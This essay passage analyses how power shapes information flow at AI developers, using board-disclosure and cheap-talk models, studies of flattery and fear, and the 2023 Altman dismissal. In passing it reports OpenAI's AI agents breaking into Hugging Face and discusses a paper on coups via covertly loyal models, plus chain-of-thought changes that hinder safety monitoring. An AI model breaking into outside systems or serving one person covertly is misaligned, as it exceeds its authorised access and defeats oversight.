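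A stripped-down version, which is much simpler than Adams and Ferreira's own equations, shows where this leads. Let A be what good advice is worth to the chief executive, and L what it costs the chief executive when the board overrules them. An informed board overrules with probability q, and an uninformed one with the lower probability u. Disclosure then pays if

A > (q − u)·L

Suppose that the better advice an informed board can give is worth 10 to the chief executive (A), and that being overruled is a loss of 50 (L). A friendly board overrules 5% of the time when uninformed and 15% when informed. Disclosure raises the expected loss by 5, which is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive discloses. A strict board overrules 10% of the time when uninformed and 50% when informed. Disclosure then raises the expected loss by 20, so the chief executive withholds the information.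 As a result, the strict board overrules less often than the friendly board, 10% of the time rather than 15%, and gives worse advice because it is uninformed.

This is why Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be best for shareholders. (Only up to a point, since a board that never overrules anybody would hear everything and do nothing about it.)

The theory is hard to test. Large studies of American companies have generally found no systematic relation between board independence and performance. This fits a theory in which strictness both helps and hurts, but it also fits the possibility that independence matters little. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest that many such results reflect both how companies select directors and what the directors then do. A company in trouble may appoint tougher directors, and its poor results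 would then be weak evidence about the effect of toughness. Performance figures also don't record what the chief executive told the board, which is what matters here.

The simplified version also suggests how to avoid this secrecy. If the strict board has its own sources, such as staff or outside assessors, it might overrule the chief executive 40% of the time even when the chief executive tells it nothing. Disclosure would then leave the chief executive only 5 worse off again, with little reason to stay silent. Strict monitoring causes secrecy mainly when directors depend on the chief executive for their facts. In 2023, some of OpenAI's directors complained that they depended on Altman in this way.

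The case is harder when a founder thinks no director understands the technology, because that founder puts A at close to zero and has no reason to inform any board that might interfere.

In the model, a board's strictness depends on how far the directors' wishes differ from the chief executive's, which legal documents alone can't show. Anthropic's board may look strict because an independent trust elects most of the directors, but directors who share Dario Amodei's views on safety could be friendly in the model's sense even if they own no shares.

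### Executives who each know a part

A leader can't run a company while keeping its executives ignorant, but can give each of them only part of the information. For example, a chief executive deciding when to release a model might, in separate meetings, tell the head of research that it has failed some tests, the head of sales that a large customer is waiting, and the head of finance that cash is short. If any of them then argues for a particular date, the chief executive can truthfully reply that they don't know all the relevant facts.

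When a leader withholds information from executives, they come to depend on the leader for the missing facts and for news of what their colleagues think. Executives who want to check what the leader tells them have to ask colleagues, which reveals their doubts to people who may be competing with them for promotion. This makes opposition harder to organise, even if everyone privately disagrees with the leader.

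In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, a superior never benefits from keeping a subordinate ignorant, because the subordinate's favourite project is always worth at least something to the superior. In the earlier example, the head of research's choice prevailed 64% of the time. If the chief executive withholds enough information to halve the head of research's chance of being informed, that figure falls to 32%. The chief executive's own choice still prevails only 20% of the time, and the share of cases in which nothing happens rises from 16% to 48%.

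So a leader who withholds information from a subordinate must care about something the model leaves out. The subordinate may want the leader's job, or the leader may like deciding things for its own sake. Or their goals may be so far apart that the leader would rather have no proposal than the subordinate's. This could well be true in a dispute over safety and speed. A chief executive who regards a six-month delay as a disaster has a motive to keep the head of safety away from facts that would support one, though this isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

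Leaders may also have an innocent reason to meet executives separately, since such meetings are quick and the head of finance has no use for most technical detail. A fair test is how the leader reacts when executives share what they've been told. A leader who is only saving time shouldn't mind, but the vice-presidents at Alpha felt they had to pool their information in secret.

### How AI developers restrict what staff know

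Secrecy towards staff is easier to justify than secrecy towards directors or executives. Researchers often move between AI developers, and a useful idea about how to train a model may fit in a sentence, so compartmentalisation is an ordinary response.

OpenAI calls its system for restricting information "information tenting". *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* (City AM, July 2025) reports that staff may discuss a project only once the company has formally admitted them to it, and that the system separates even senior people from one another. An early example was o1, OpenAI's first model to reason step by step before answering. According to The Decoder, only people with clearance could discuss it with those building it. Both accounts draw on the same *Financial Times* report, so they amount to one source. That report cited several unnamed people close to OpenAI, according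 to SiliconANGLE (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the company was investing heavily in security and was not responding to any particular breach.

According to the reports, OpenAI sped up these measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Keeping OpenAI's employees from talking to one another would do little to stop distillation, because anyone with access to a model's answers can attempt it. Tenting makes more sense as a defence against spies, leaks and departing staff.

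The restrictions outsiders have seen at Meta are physical. In 2025, the company put a small research group called TBD Lab beside Zuckerberg's desk. A journalist who walked through the area that September confirmed in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* that it requires privileged badge access. Huang's *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reported two layers of security. The group had about 50 members, according to Fortune (2025), and one researcher on the wider superintelligence team resigned within a month and returned to OpenAI. A company that loses people to competitors this quickly has reason to limit what newcomers learn. The arrangement also gives a few dozen people daily contact with Zuckerberg that other researchers at Meta lack. Outsiders can't tell from the restricted access whether he cared more about secrecy or this contact, or how much the group tells everyone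 else.

Staff sometimes lose access because of a government order rather than an executive's decision. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company disabled both models for everyone, including its staff.

### What secrecy costs safety reviewers

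City AM reported that tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. It can cause greater problems for people who check whether a model is safe, because the facts they most need may be the ones the company most wants to protect.

The architecture of recent models is an example. Many safety researchers rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to find out what the model is trying to do. In 2026, OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before writing each part of that reasoning. This seems to make them more capable and may make their reasoning harder to follow, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. A reviewer who doesn't know about such a change may trust a chain of thought that has become less informative.

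Architecture is also the information developers are least willing to share. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except for categories it said had a high risk of leaking, including model architectures. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since an architecture that makes models more capable would be valuable to any competitor. But the exception means that METR's staff could work inside Anthropic and still lack information relevant to whether their methods work.

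### Exclusive access as a danger in itself

Limiting who knows about a model usually also limits who can use it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, and they describe exclusive access to the most capable systems as one route. Davidson discussed the paper in Filan's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

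"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse. Refusal would matter less if AI systems could do these jobs. The leaders of an AI company might get such systems before anyone else and could run many copies at once to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons. If only a few people knew what the systems could do, hardly anyone would be able to object. Secrecy would also make it easier to train a model to be covertly loyal to one person, since fewer people would see how the company had trained it.

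A milder form of the argument applies inside a company, even without a coup. Employees' threat to resign helped Altman return in 2023, and employees could also use that threat against a leader, but only while the company needs them. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Engineers are still needed to decide what to build and check the result, but this suggests that a threat to resign could lose force over time, and fastest at a company where only the leader's circle could use the best model.

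One objection is that wider access is dangerous too, because each additional user might misuse the model. Transformer describes the worry that a malicious insider could mount a large cyberattack with a model that lacks the usual safeguards, or could give a model to a foreign government. This is a good reason not to give everybody an unrestricted model, but a weaker reason not to let more people see how the few who have access are using it. A company could limit the model to 20 users and still send a record of their use to directors or an outside auditor.

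Another objection is that no single leader has such a monopoly. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises an Axios report of November 2026, mentions mathematical proofs made with unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive with dangerous ambitions at either company would have to contend with the other. This is reassuring only while the companies' models are similarly capable, and even then one company may not know what the other is doing.

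Critics can also doubt the later steps. Armies, courts and voters would still exist even if someone had a very capable AI system, and running a country takes cooperation that may be hard to automate. Davidson and his co-authors describe a future risk, and no public evidence shows an AI company's leader attempting anything like it.

Caution can itself produce exclusive access, because the longer a company holds a model back from the public, the longer its own people are the only ones who have it. According to the Axios report, insiders were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only because they might be too dangerous to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

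### A test for hard cases

A leader can sincerely fear spies and also enjoy knowing more than everyone else, so asking about motives rarely settles whether a restriction is political. It is easier to check procedure, such as whether there is a written rule about who may know what, whether that rule binds the leader, and whether an excluded reviewer can appeal to someone other than the person who excluded them.

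A rule can bind leaders who are entitled to see everything, as long as they must follow the same procedure as others to give an ally access or deny it to a critic. The Commerce Department's order would easily meet this criterion, since Anthropic's executives had no power to exempt a favourite colleague. A restriction could meet all three criteria and still be unwise, and a company with 20 employees might fail the first only because nobody has written anything down yet.

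OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is hard to judge but unusually well documented. That summer, OpenAI let METR investigate how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI told the *Journal* that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he warned internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR.

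On September 1, *The Information*, a technology news site, published a story about the new architecture, and OpenAI began looking for a leaker. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR, and examined the phones of Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company then fired all three. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the site.

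OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the written rule. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes a statement from OpenAI's research leaders that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt. Wang, by contrast, says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she says she opened by mistake and reported at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. A policy very probably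 exists, but its text isn't public, and it is unclear whether it specified what someone in Korbak's position could discuss and how.

It is not known whether the policy applies to executives. The researchers claim in their open letter that they coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If they did, it matters whether OpenAI also examined the directors' and executives' phones, but no published account establishes this. The published accounts also don't show that Altman personally ordered the restrictions or the dismissals.

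The right of appeal looks weakest. Balesni discussed a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with a director and a senior executive, so he could get a hearing on policy. But Korbak could object to limits on what METR could see only to the company that set them, and the reports mention no independent body with the power to overrule it. The three wrote to the board and OpenAI's safety committees after losing their jobs, and the company stood by its decision.

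This isn't enough evidence to show that OpenAI withheld information for political reasons. OpenAI had reason to investigate a leak, and it let in outside investigators when their findings were likely to embarrass it. But its managers decided how much METR could learn about the company's failure, and a reviewer in that position can't easily tell whether information is being withheld because it must stay secret or because secrecy suits the company.

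## Why subordinates tell powerful leaders less than they know

A leader who controls what everyone else knows still depends on subordinates for bad news. At an AI developer, the people who test a model usually learn that something is wrong with it before the chief executive does. They may keep quiet out of fear, but in theory they would withhold some information even if nobody ever punished them for speaking.

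### Why exact warnings aren't believed

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what happens when one person has the information and another makes the decision. In their model, the informed person's choice of what to say has no direct consequence for them, the decision-maker cannot check what they hear, and the two want slightly different things.

Suppose a chief executive must decide how long to delay a model's release, on a scale from 0 (release it now) to 1 (wait a year). Call the chosen delay y. A safety researcher has tested the model and knows θ, the delay the chief executive would choose if they knew everything the researcher knows. The chief executive knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The researcher is a little more cautious and would always prefer a delay of θ + b, where b is the researcher's bias. Let b be 0.05,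 or about 18 days. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual delay and the one they want:

- chief executive: (y − θ)²
- researcher: (y − θ − b)²

Although these two people nearly agree, the researcher cannot credibly report exact figures. If the chief executive believed them, the researcher would add 18 days to each one. The chief executive would then start subtracting 18 days, the researcher would add more to compensate, and the figures would soon be meaningless. Crawford and Sobel proved that the researcher can credibly reveal only which of several ranges θ falls into.

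The ranges must leave researchers no reason to exaggerate. When the chief executive hears a range, their best response is to choose its midpoint. A researcher whose θ lies on the border between two ranges must therefore like the two midpoints equally, so θ + b must be halfway between them. This means each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, which is 0.2 here. If the lowest range has width w, three ranges fit when w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.13. Four ranges cannot fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

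So the researcher can send at most three distinct messages. The first means that the model needs a delay of less than 1.6 months, and the chief executive waits about 0.8 months. The second means that it needs 1.6 to 5.6 months, and the chief executive waits 3.6 months. The third means that it needs more than 5.6 months, and the chief executive waits 8.8 months.

The most serious warnings are therefore the vaguest. If a researcher finds a problem that would justify a year's delay even by the chief executive's own standards, the chief executive will grant less than nine months, because they can't distinguish this warning from one about a problem that justifies only six months.

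The chief executive's expected loss is about 0.016. It would be 0.083 with no information at all, and 0.0025 if the chief executive simply let the researcher decide. Taking square roots turns these into typical errors of about 1.5 months, 3.5 months and 18 days. The researcher loses from the vagueness too, and would be better off if they could somehow bind themselves to report θ exactly. (Three messages is also the best case. The model allows a worse outcome in which the chief executive ignores every warning and the researcher, knowing this, doesn't bother to make them informative.)

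The model may apply less well to a real safety team, because it assumes that the chief executive can't check anything, and a researcher can often show a failed test or a transcript of an AI system misbehaving. Vagueness is a bigger problem for judgements, such as whether a failure in testing is likely to recur in use. The model also leaves out reputation. A researcher who expects to report on many AI systems has a reason not to exaggerate about the current one.

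In the model, information is lost because the chief executive and the subordinate who knows the facts have different goals. The model leaves out fear and the chief executive's temper, so a mild chief executive who decides everything would hear the same three messages as a frightening one.

### Letting the researcher decide

If information gets lost on the way up, a leader can delegate the decision to the person who has the information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating with keeping the decision and relying on what the subordinate reports. It finds that the leader does better by delegating unless the difference between their goals is large relative to the leader's uncertainty.

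| Researcher's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Chief executive's loss if they listen and then decide | Chief executive's loss if the researcher decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The chief executive does best by delegating until the bias reaches about 0.29, or three and a half months on a scale of a year. Beyond that, the researcher is so much more cautious that the chief executive does better to decide without any information. When the bias is 0.25 or more, the researcher cannot say anything credible, so in this example a leader who can learn anything by listening would do even better by delegating.

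Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the leader worse off, unless the leader and subordinate have extremely different goals. A plausible reason is that a subordinate who expects a veto proposes what they think will be approved rather than what they think is best. If an AI company lets its safety team recommend a release date but the chief executive can overrule it, this may bring back much of the vagueness that delegation was supposed to remove.

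In Aghion and Tirole's model, described earlier, delegation encourages subordinates to find things out, while in Dessein's it makes better use of what they already know. Both results favour decentralised power, but they depend on the subordinate knowing more than the leader about what matters. A head of safety may know nothing about how much cash the company has left or when a competitor will release its next model. A chief executive who delegated the release date would waste their own knowledge of these things, so the figures in the table overstate the gain from delegation. Dessein identifies cases in which the leader should hand control to an intermediary instead. At an AI developer, the intermediary might be an executive who is more cautious than the chief executive but less cautious than the safety team.

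### Agreeing with the boss

In the release example, the researcher holds back because the two want different things. The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that subordinates may also distort reports when everyone has the same goals. Suppose a manager can't directly observe whether an employee has investigated a question properly, so the manager rewards the employee when the answer matches the manager's own rough impression. An employee who has some idea of what the manager thinks will adjust the answer towards that impression.

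When an employee's pay depends on agreeing with the manager, the opinion they report partly repeats the manager's own. Weakening that link makes employees more honest but also gives them less reason to investigate. AI safety research fits Prendergast's assumptions quite well. Whether a model is dangerous may remain unclear for years, so a manager who must decide on promotions before then has little to go on except whether a researcher's conclusions seem sensible, which in practice often means close to the manager's own.

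This theory applies to any leader who judges subordinates by their opinions, dominant or not. But if one person's impression decides everyone's career, everyone shades their reports towards the same view. With several powerful executives, subordinates would still shade their reports, but in different directions, so a disagreement among the executives would show up in the reports.

In *Set Up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) used surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007 to study flattery and opinion conformity, which means telling someone that you share their view. Chief executives with high social status received more of both. They then became overconfident about their strategic judgement and were less likely to change strategy when the company did badly. Further analysis suggested that poor performance then tended to persist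 and might eventually lead to the chief executive losing their job.

Subordinates can also withhold information by flattering a leader. In one of the study's 23 preliminary interviews, a manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch. The manager didn't mention that industry conditions had been improving at the same time and could have been the main reason for the recovery. Everything the chief executive heard may have been true, but it left him with a less accurate idea of how good his strategy was.

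Park and colleagues use "status" to mean roughly what Finkelstein called prestige. Prestige is only one source of power, so the study doesn't show whether a chief executive who dominates through votes attracts as much flattery. Part of the incentive was specific to large American companies, where a favoured manager might get a recommendation for a seat on another board. A senior AI researcher with several job offers has less need of such favours, but a researcher who wants more computing power for a project may badly need the chief executive's support.

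### Leaders who do most of the talking

*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments on whether feeling powerful makes a leader a worse listener. The researchers randomly assigned people to teams and leaders to conditions, which should make cause and effect much clearer than in a survey.

The first experiment put 106 students into 20 teams for a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Each member had different information, such as on the weather, supplies or health, and teams that failed to share it did badly. The day before the climb, half of the leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone. According to their teammates, these leaders talked 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the other leaders. Teammates also found them less open to ideas, and their teams achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other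 teams.

In the second, 48 teams of three had a murder to solve. Every member knew most of the clues, but eight clues were each known to only one member. The right suspect was named by 25% of teams when the leader had done the writing exercise, compared with 75% when the leader had written about grocery shopping. The exercise made no detectable difference when the person who did it had no badge saying "LEADER". Tost and colleagues concluded that people put up with a domineering colleague only if he or she has a formal position.

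In the third study, 38 teams of four chose a finance chief. None of the nine teams under a leader who felt powerful picked the best candidate, compared with five of the nine under other leaders. The difference disappeared when the instructions told leaders that every member had something unique to contribute. The evidence for this easy remedy is weak, because the test of whether the reminder changed the effect of power on the team's choice fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08).

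Even if their results hold, these experiments tested only the effects of leaders feeling powerful. None of the leaders could dismiss anyone, and nobody's career was at stake. The experiments also don't show that anyone deliberately withheld information, since a clue may have gone unmentioned simply because the leader kept talking.

A more serious reason for caution is the record of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors. According to Data Colada's *Fake data*, a collection of blog posts by the researchers who investigated her work, they published evidence of fraud in four articles she co-authored, all of which have since been retracted. Isaac reported in *The Harvard Crimson* that a Harvard committee found her responsible for research misconduct and recommended her dismissal. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations and sued the university, but a judge ruled against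 her on all eight claims, according to Chavez (2026) in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. She has since asked the judge to reconsider her breach of contract claim, as Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

The paper on leaders and teams is not one of the four retracted articles. But Gino was involved in collecting the data for all three of its experiments, according to Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her collaborators about each study they had worked on with her and does not vet their answers. Both of her co-authors on this paper responded. Involvement in collecting data is not evidence of tampering with it. The project also lists her as involved in all four studies in a companion paper on why powerful people ignore advice, so that paper is not independent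 confirmation.

Some of the results would call for caution no matter who had collected them. In the Everest experiment, the gap in talking time was nearly three times the typical spread between teams, a very large effect to get from a few sentences written the day before. Teammates estimated the talking time from memory, and the evidence that such estimates match recordings comes from earlier work by the same three authors. Until an independent team repeats the experiments, it seems best to give their results almost no weight.

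Researchers working without Gino have also studied this question. In *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003), Amy Edmondson followed surgical teams at 16 hospitals as they learned a new heart surgery technique. Nurses and technicians spoke up more readily when the surgeon explained why their observations mattered and played down rank. For *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed more than 3,000 employees of a restaurant chain. Employees who saw their manager as open to ideas were more likely to suggest improvements, largely because they felt safe doing so.

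Neither study assigned leaders at random, so employees who would have spoken up anyway may have made their managers more open. Still, surgeons have much the same authority in every operating room, as do managers across a restaurant chain, but their subordinates differed in how much they held back. Power alone therefore doesn't easily explain the silence, and how leaders treat people who speak up also seems to matter a good deal.

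### Fear at Nokia

Nokia's loss of the smartphone market is a well-known case of bad news failing to reach the top of a technology company. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy used 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to reconstruct what happened from 2005 to 2010, when Apple and Google overtook Nokia.

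Nokia's middle managers were afraid of top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting at people who brought bad news. The middle managers kept quiet about problems with the company's operating system or promised more than their teams could deliver. Top managers, who were afraid of competitors and shareholders, pressed for faster results without explaining how serious the outside threat was, so middle managers underestimated it. The top managers heard optimistic reports, believed that Nokia could catch up with its existing software, and invested too little in replacing it.

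A developer in a race could easily repeat this. A chief executive worried about a competitor might demand a model by a certain date. Nobody testing it would want to be the one who delays it, so the testers would report that they were nearly finished. The chief executive would then sincerely believe that the safety work was on schedule.

The Nokia case is less useful as evidence about concentrated power, because Nokia was a large listed company without a controlling founder, and its middle managers feared several people at the top rather than one. The case suggests that fear can silence subordinates even without a dominant chief executive. Vuori and Huy didn't compare Nokia with a similar company where power was distributed differently, so we can't tell from their study whether a dominant chief executive makes the fear worse. The interviewees were also explaining a famous failure after the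 fact, when it is more comfortable to say they were afraid to report problems than to admit they hadn't noticed them.

### Contracts, shares and loyalty at AI developers

The clearest documentary evidence of pressure to stay silent at an AI developer concerns people leaving the company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

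Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the relevant passages. Within days of the first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

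In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these mostly cover illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board and outside bodies, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

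Most of this evidence is about what people can say publicly, not what they tell a dominant chief executive. An exit agreement stops former employees from talking to the public, but it doesn't stop a current employee from telling the chief executive that a model is unsafe. It affects what leaders know only indirectly, although the effect could be significant for directors. Without the agreement, they might learn from a former employee's public criticism what managers had not told them.

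Equity gives employees a reason not to give public warnings, whether one founder dominates or several share power equally. An employee whose savings are mostly in the company's shares loses money if a warning lowers their price. Anthropic's employees have had shares with a public price since November 2026, so they can now see how much bad publicity costs them. But employees with shares may also have a strong reason to warn the chief executive privately, since a disaster would lower the price far more than a warning would.

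Loyalty can also discourage public criticism. People who believe their company is more careful than its competitors may argue fiercely in meetings but say nothing outside, because speaking out would help a developer they trust less.

If staff stay silent because of the leader, they would tell colleagues things they wouldn't tell the chief executive, and they would hide even minor bad news that could never affect the share price. They should also speak more openly under a new leader, even if their contracts and shareholdings stay the same.

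By these standards, the 2024 letter is at most suggestive evidence. All four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously, though they were not yet bound by exit agreements. They presumably feared some reaction from the company, but it could have come from Altman, a direct manager or a lawyer enforcing a confidentiality agreement. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, said he had no particular concern to report about his employer. His signature alone is far too little to show that Google DeepMind's staff feel freer to speak than OpenAI's do.

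OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raises the same difficulty. The dismissals may make their former colleagues more cautious even if the company was right about the leak, because most of those colleagues can't see the evidence and must guess what is safe to say. An anonymous survey could separate these causes much better than open letters can, particularly if staff at several developers answered the same questions about whom they would tell about a failed safety test and whom they would avoid telling.

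## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, two of Sam Altman's most senior colleagues at OpenAI told directors things about him that they did not tell him. The board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, and agreed to rehire him the following Tuesday. Several of the people involved later described these events under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against Altman and OpenAI, so outsiders know more about this dispute than about most other disputes among leaders of AI developers. But most of the witnesses had money or a reputation at stake, and some were repeating what others had told them.

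### The directors' complaints

That autumn, a board of six governed the non-profit that controlled the company. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, and Brockman was both its president and the board's chairman. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that the independent directors held no shares and that the board's responsibility was to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity.

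Toner later gave examples of what Altman had kept from the board. In a 2024 podcast interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, she said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. She repeated this in court, adding that it hadn't surprised her because she was used to a poorly informed board, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner gives much the same account without such ties. (OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and didn't expect it to become so popular, so the omission may have seemed smaller at the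 time than it does now.)

Toner also said Altman never told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, reports that the fund held $175 million and that Altman said he did not benefit from it. Mowshowitz discusses the same material in *OpenAI #12* and mentions Altman's explanation that he owned the fund temporarily, for tax reasons.

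Other complaints concerned safety approvals. Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Hagey's book, which draws on insiders' accounts, describes two incidents. In the winter of 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also allegedly failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

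An honest mistake could explain any one of these incidents. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra. Such doubts are especially damaging when a board relies on the chief executive for information, as in the friendly-boards model.

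In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of it, which McCauley had never said. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley discussed the incident in court. If this account is right, Altman was trying to turn directors against a colleague by misreporting what one of them thought, which would be the most overtly political of his alleged acts. Sutskever also objected to the article himself. In sworn testimony in October 2025, parts of which are public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" and that he had at one point supported removing Toner.

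### Sutskever's memo and its sources

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that replacing him hadn't been feasible until a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Mowshowitz counts at least five Altman loyalists on an earlier board of nine, three of whom left without being replaced. By autumn 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors could outvote Altman and Brockman four to two.

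When Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". He sent it only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Asked why he hadn't sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman.

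This secrecy counts as politics under the definition used here, since executives were privately building a case against Altman and withholding it from him. It isn't necessarily improper, because a board exists partly to hear complaints about the chief executive, and people who complain have good reason not to warn that executive. But Altman had never seen the memo, so he couldn't correct any errors in it.

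Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Many of the memo's written claims also came from her, including one that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever also passed on an unflattering claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer without asking Brockman about it.

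The memo named other executives and researchers as possible witnesses. Sutskever hadn't spoken to several of them, and he knew of no director who had. Asked why he hadn't, he said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of one of the disputed incidents, he said no.

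| Allegation against Altman | Source | How the source knew |
|---|---|---|
| Did not tell the board about ChatGPT's release in advance | Toner, in an interview and under oath | As a director |
| Misreported the approvals for GPT-4 | Toner in general terms; details in Hagey's book | As a director; insiders' accounts |
| Told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever, under oath | First-hand for what Altman told Sutskever |
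| Misled Murati about whether a model needed a safety review | Murati, under oath | First-hand for what Altman told Murati |
| Set Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other | Sutskever's memo | From Murati |
| Lost the Y Combinator job for similar behaviour | Sutskever's memo | From Murati, who had talked to Lightcap |

Murati's own testimony strengthened part of this evidence. The review in question was for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go before the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models. She testified that this was false. Sutskever had made the same allegation in his memo but couldn't say whether the model had gone through the review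 or whether Altman had wanted it to.

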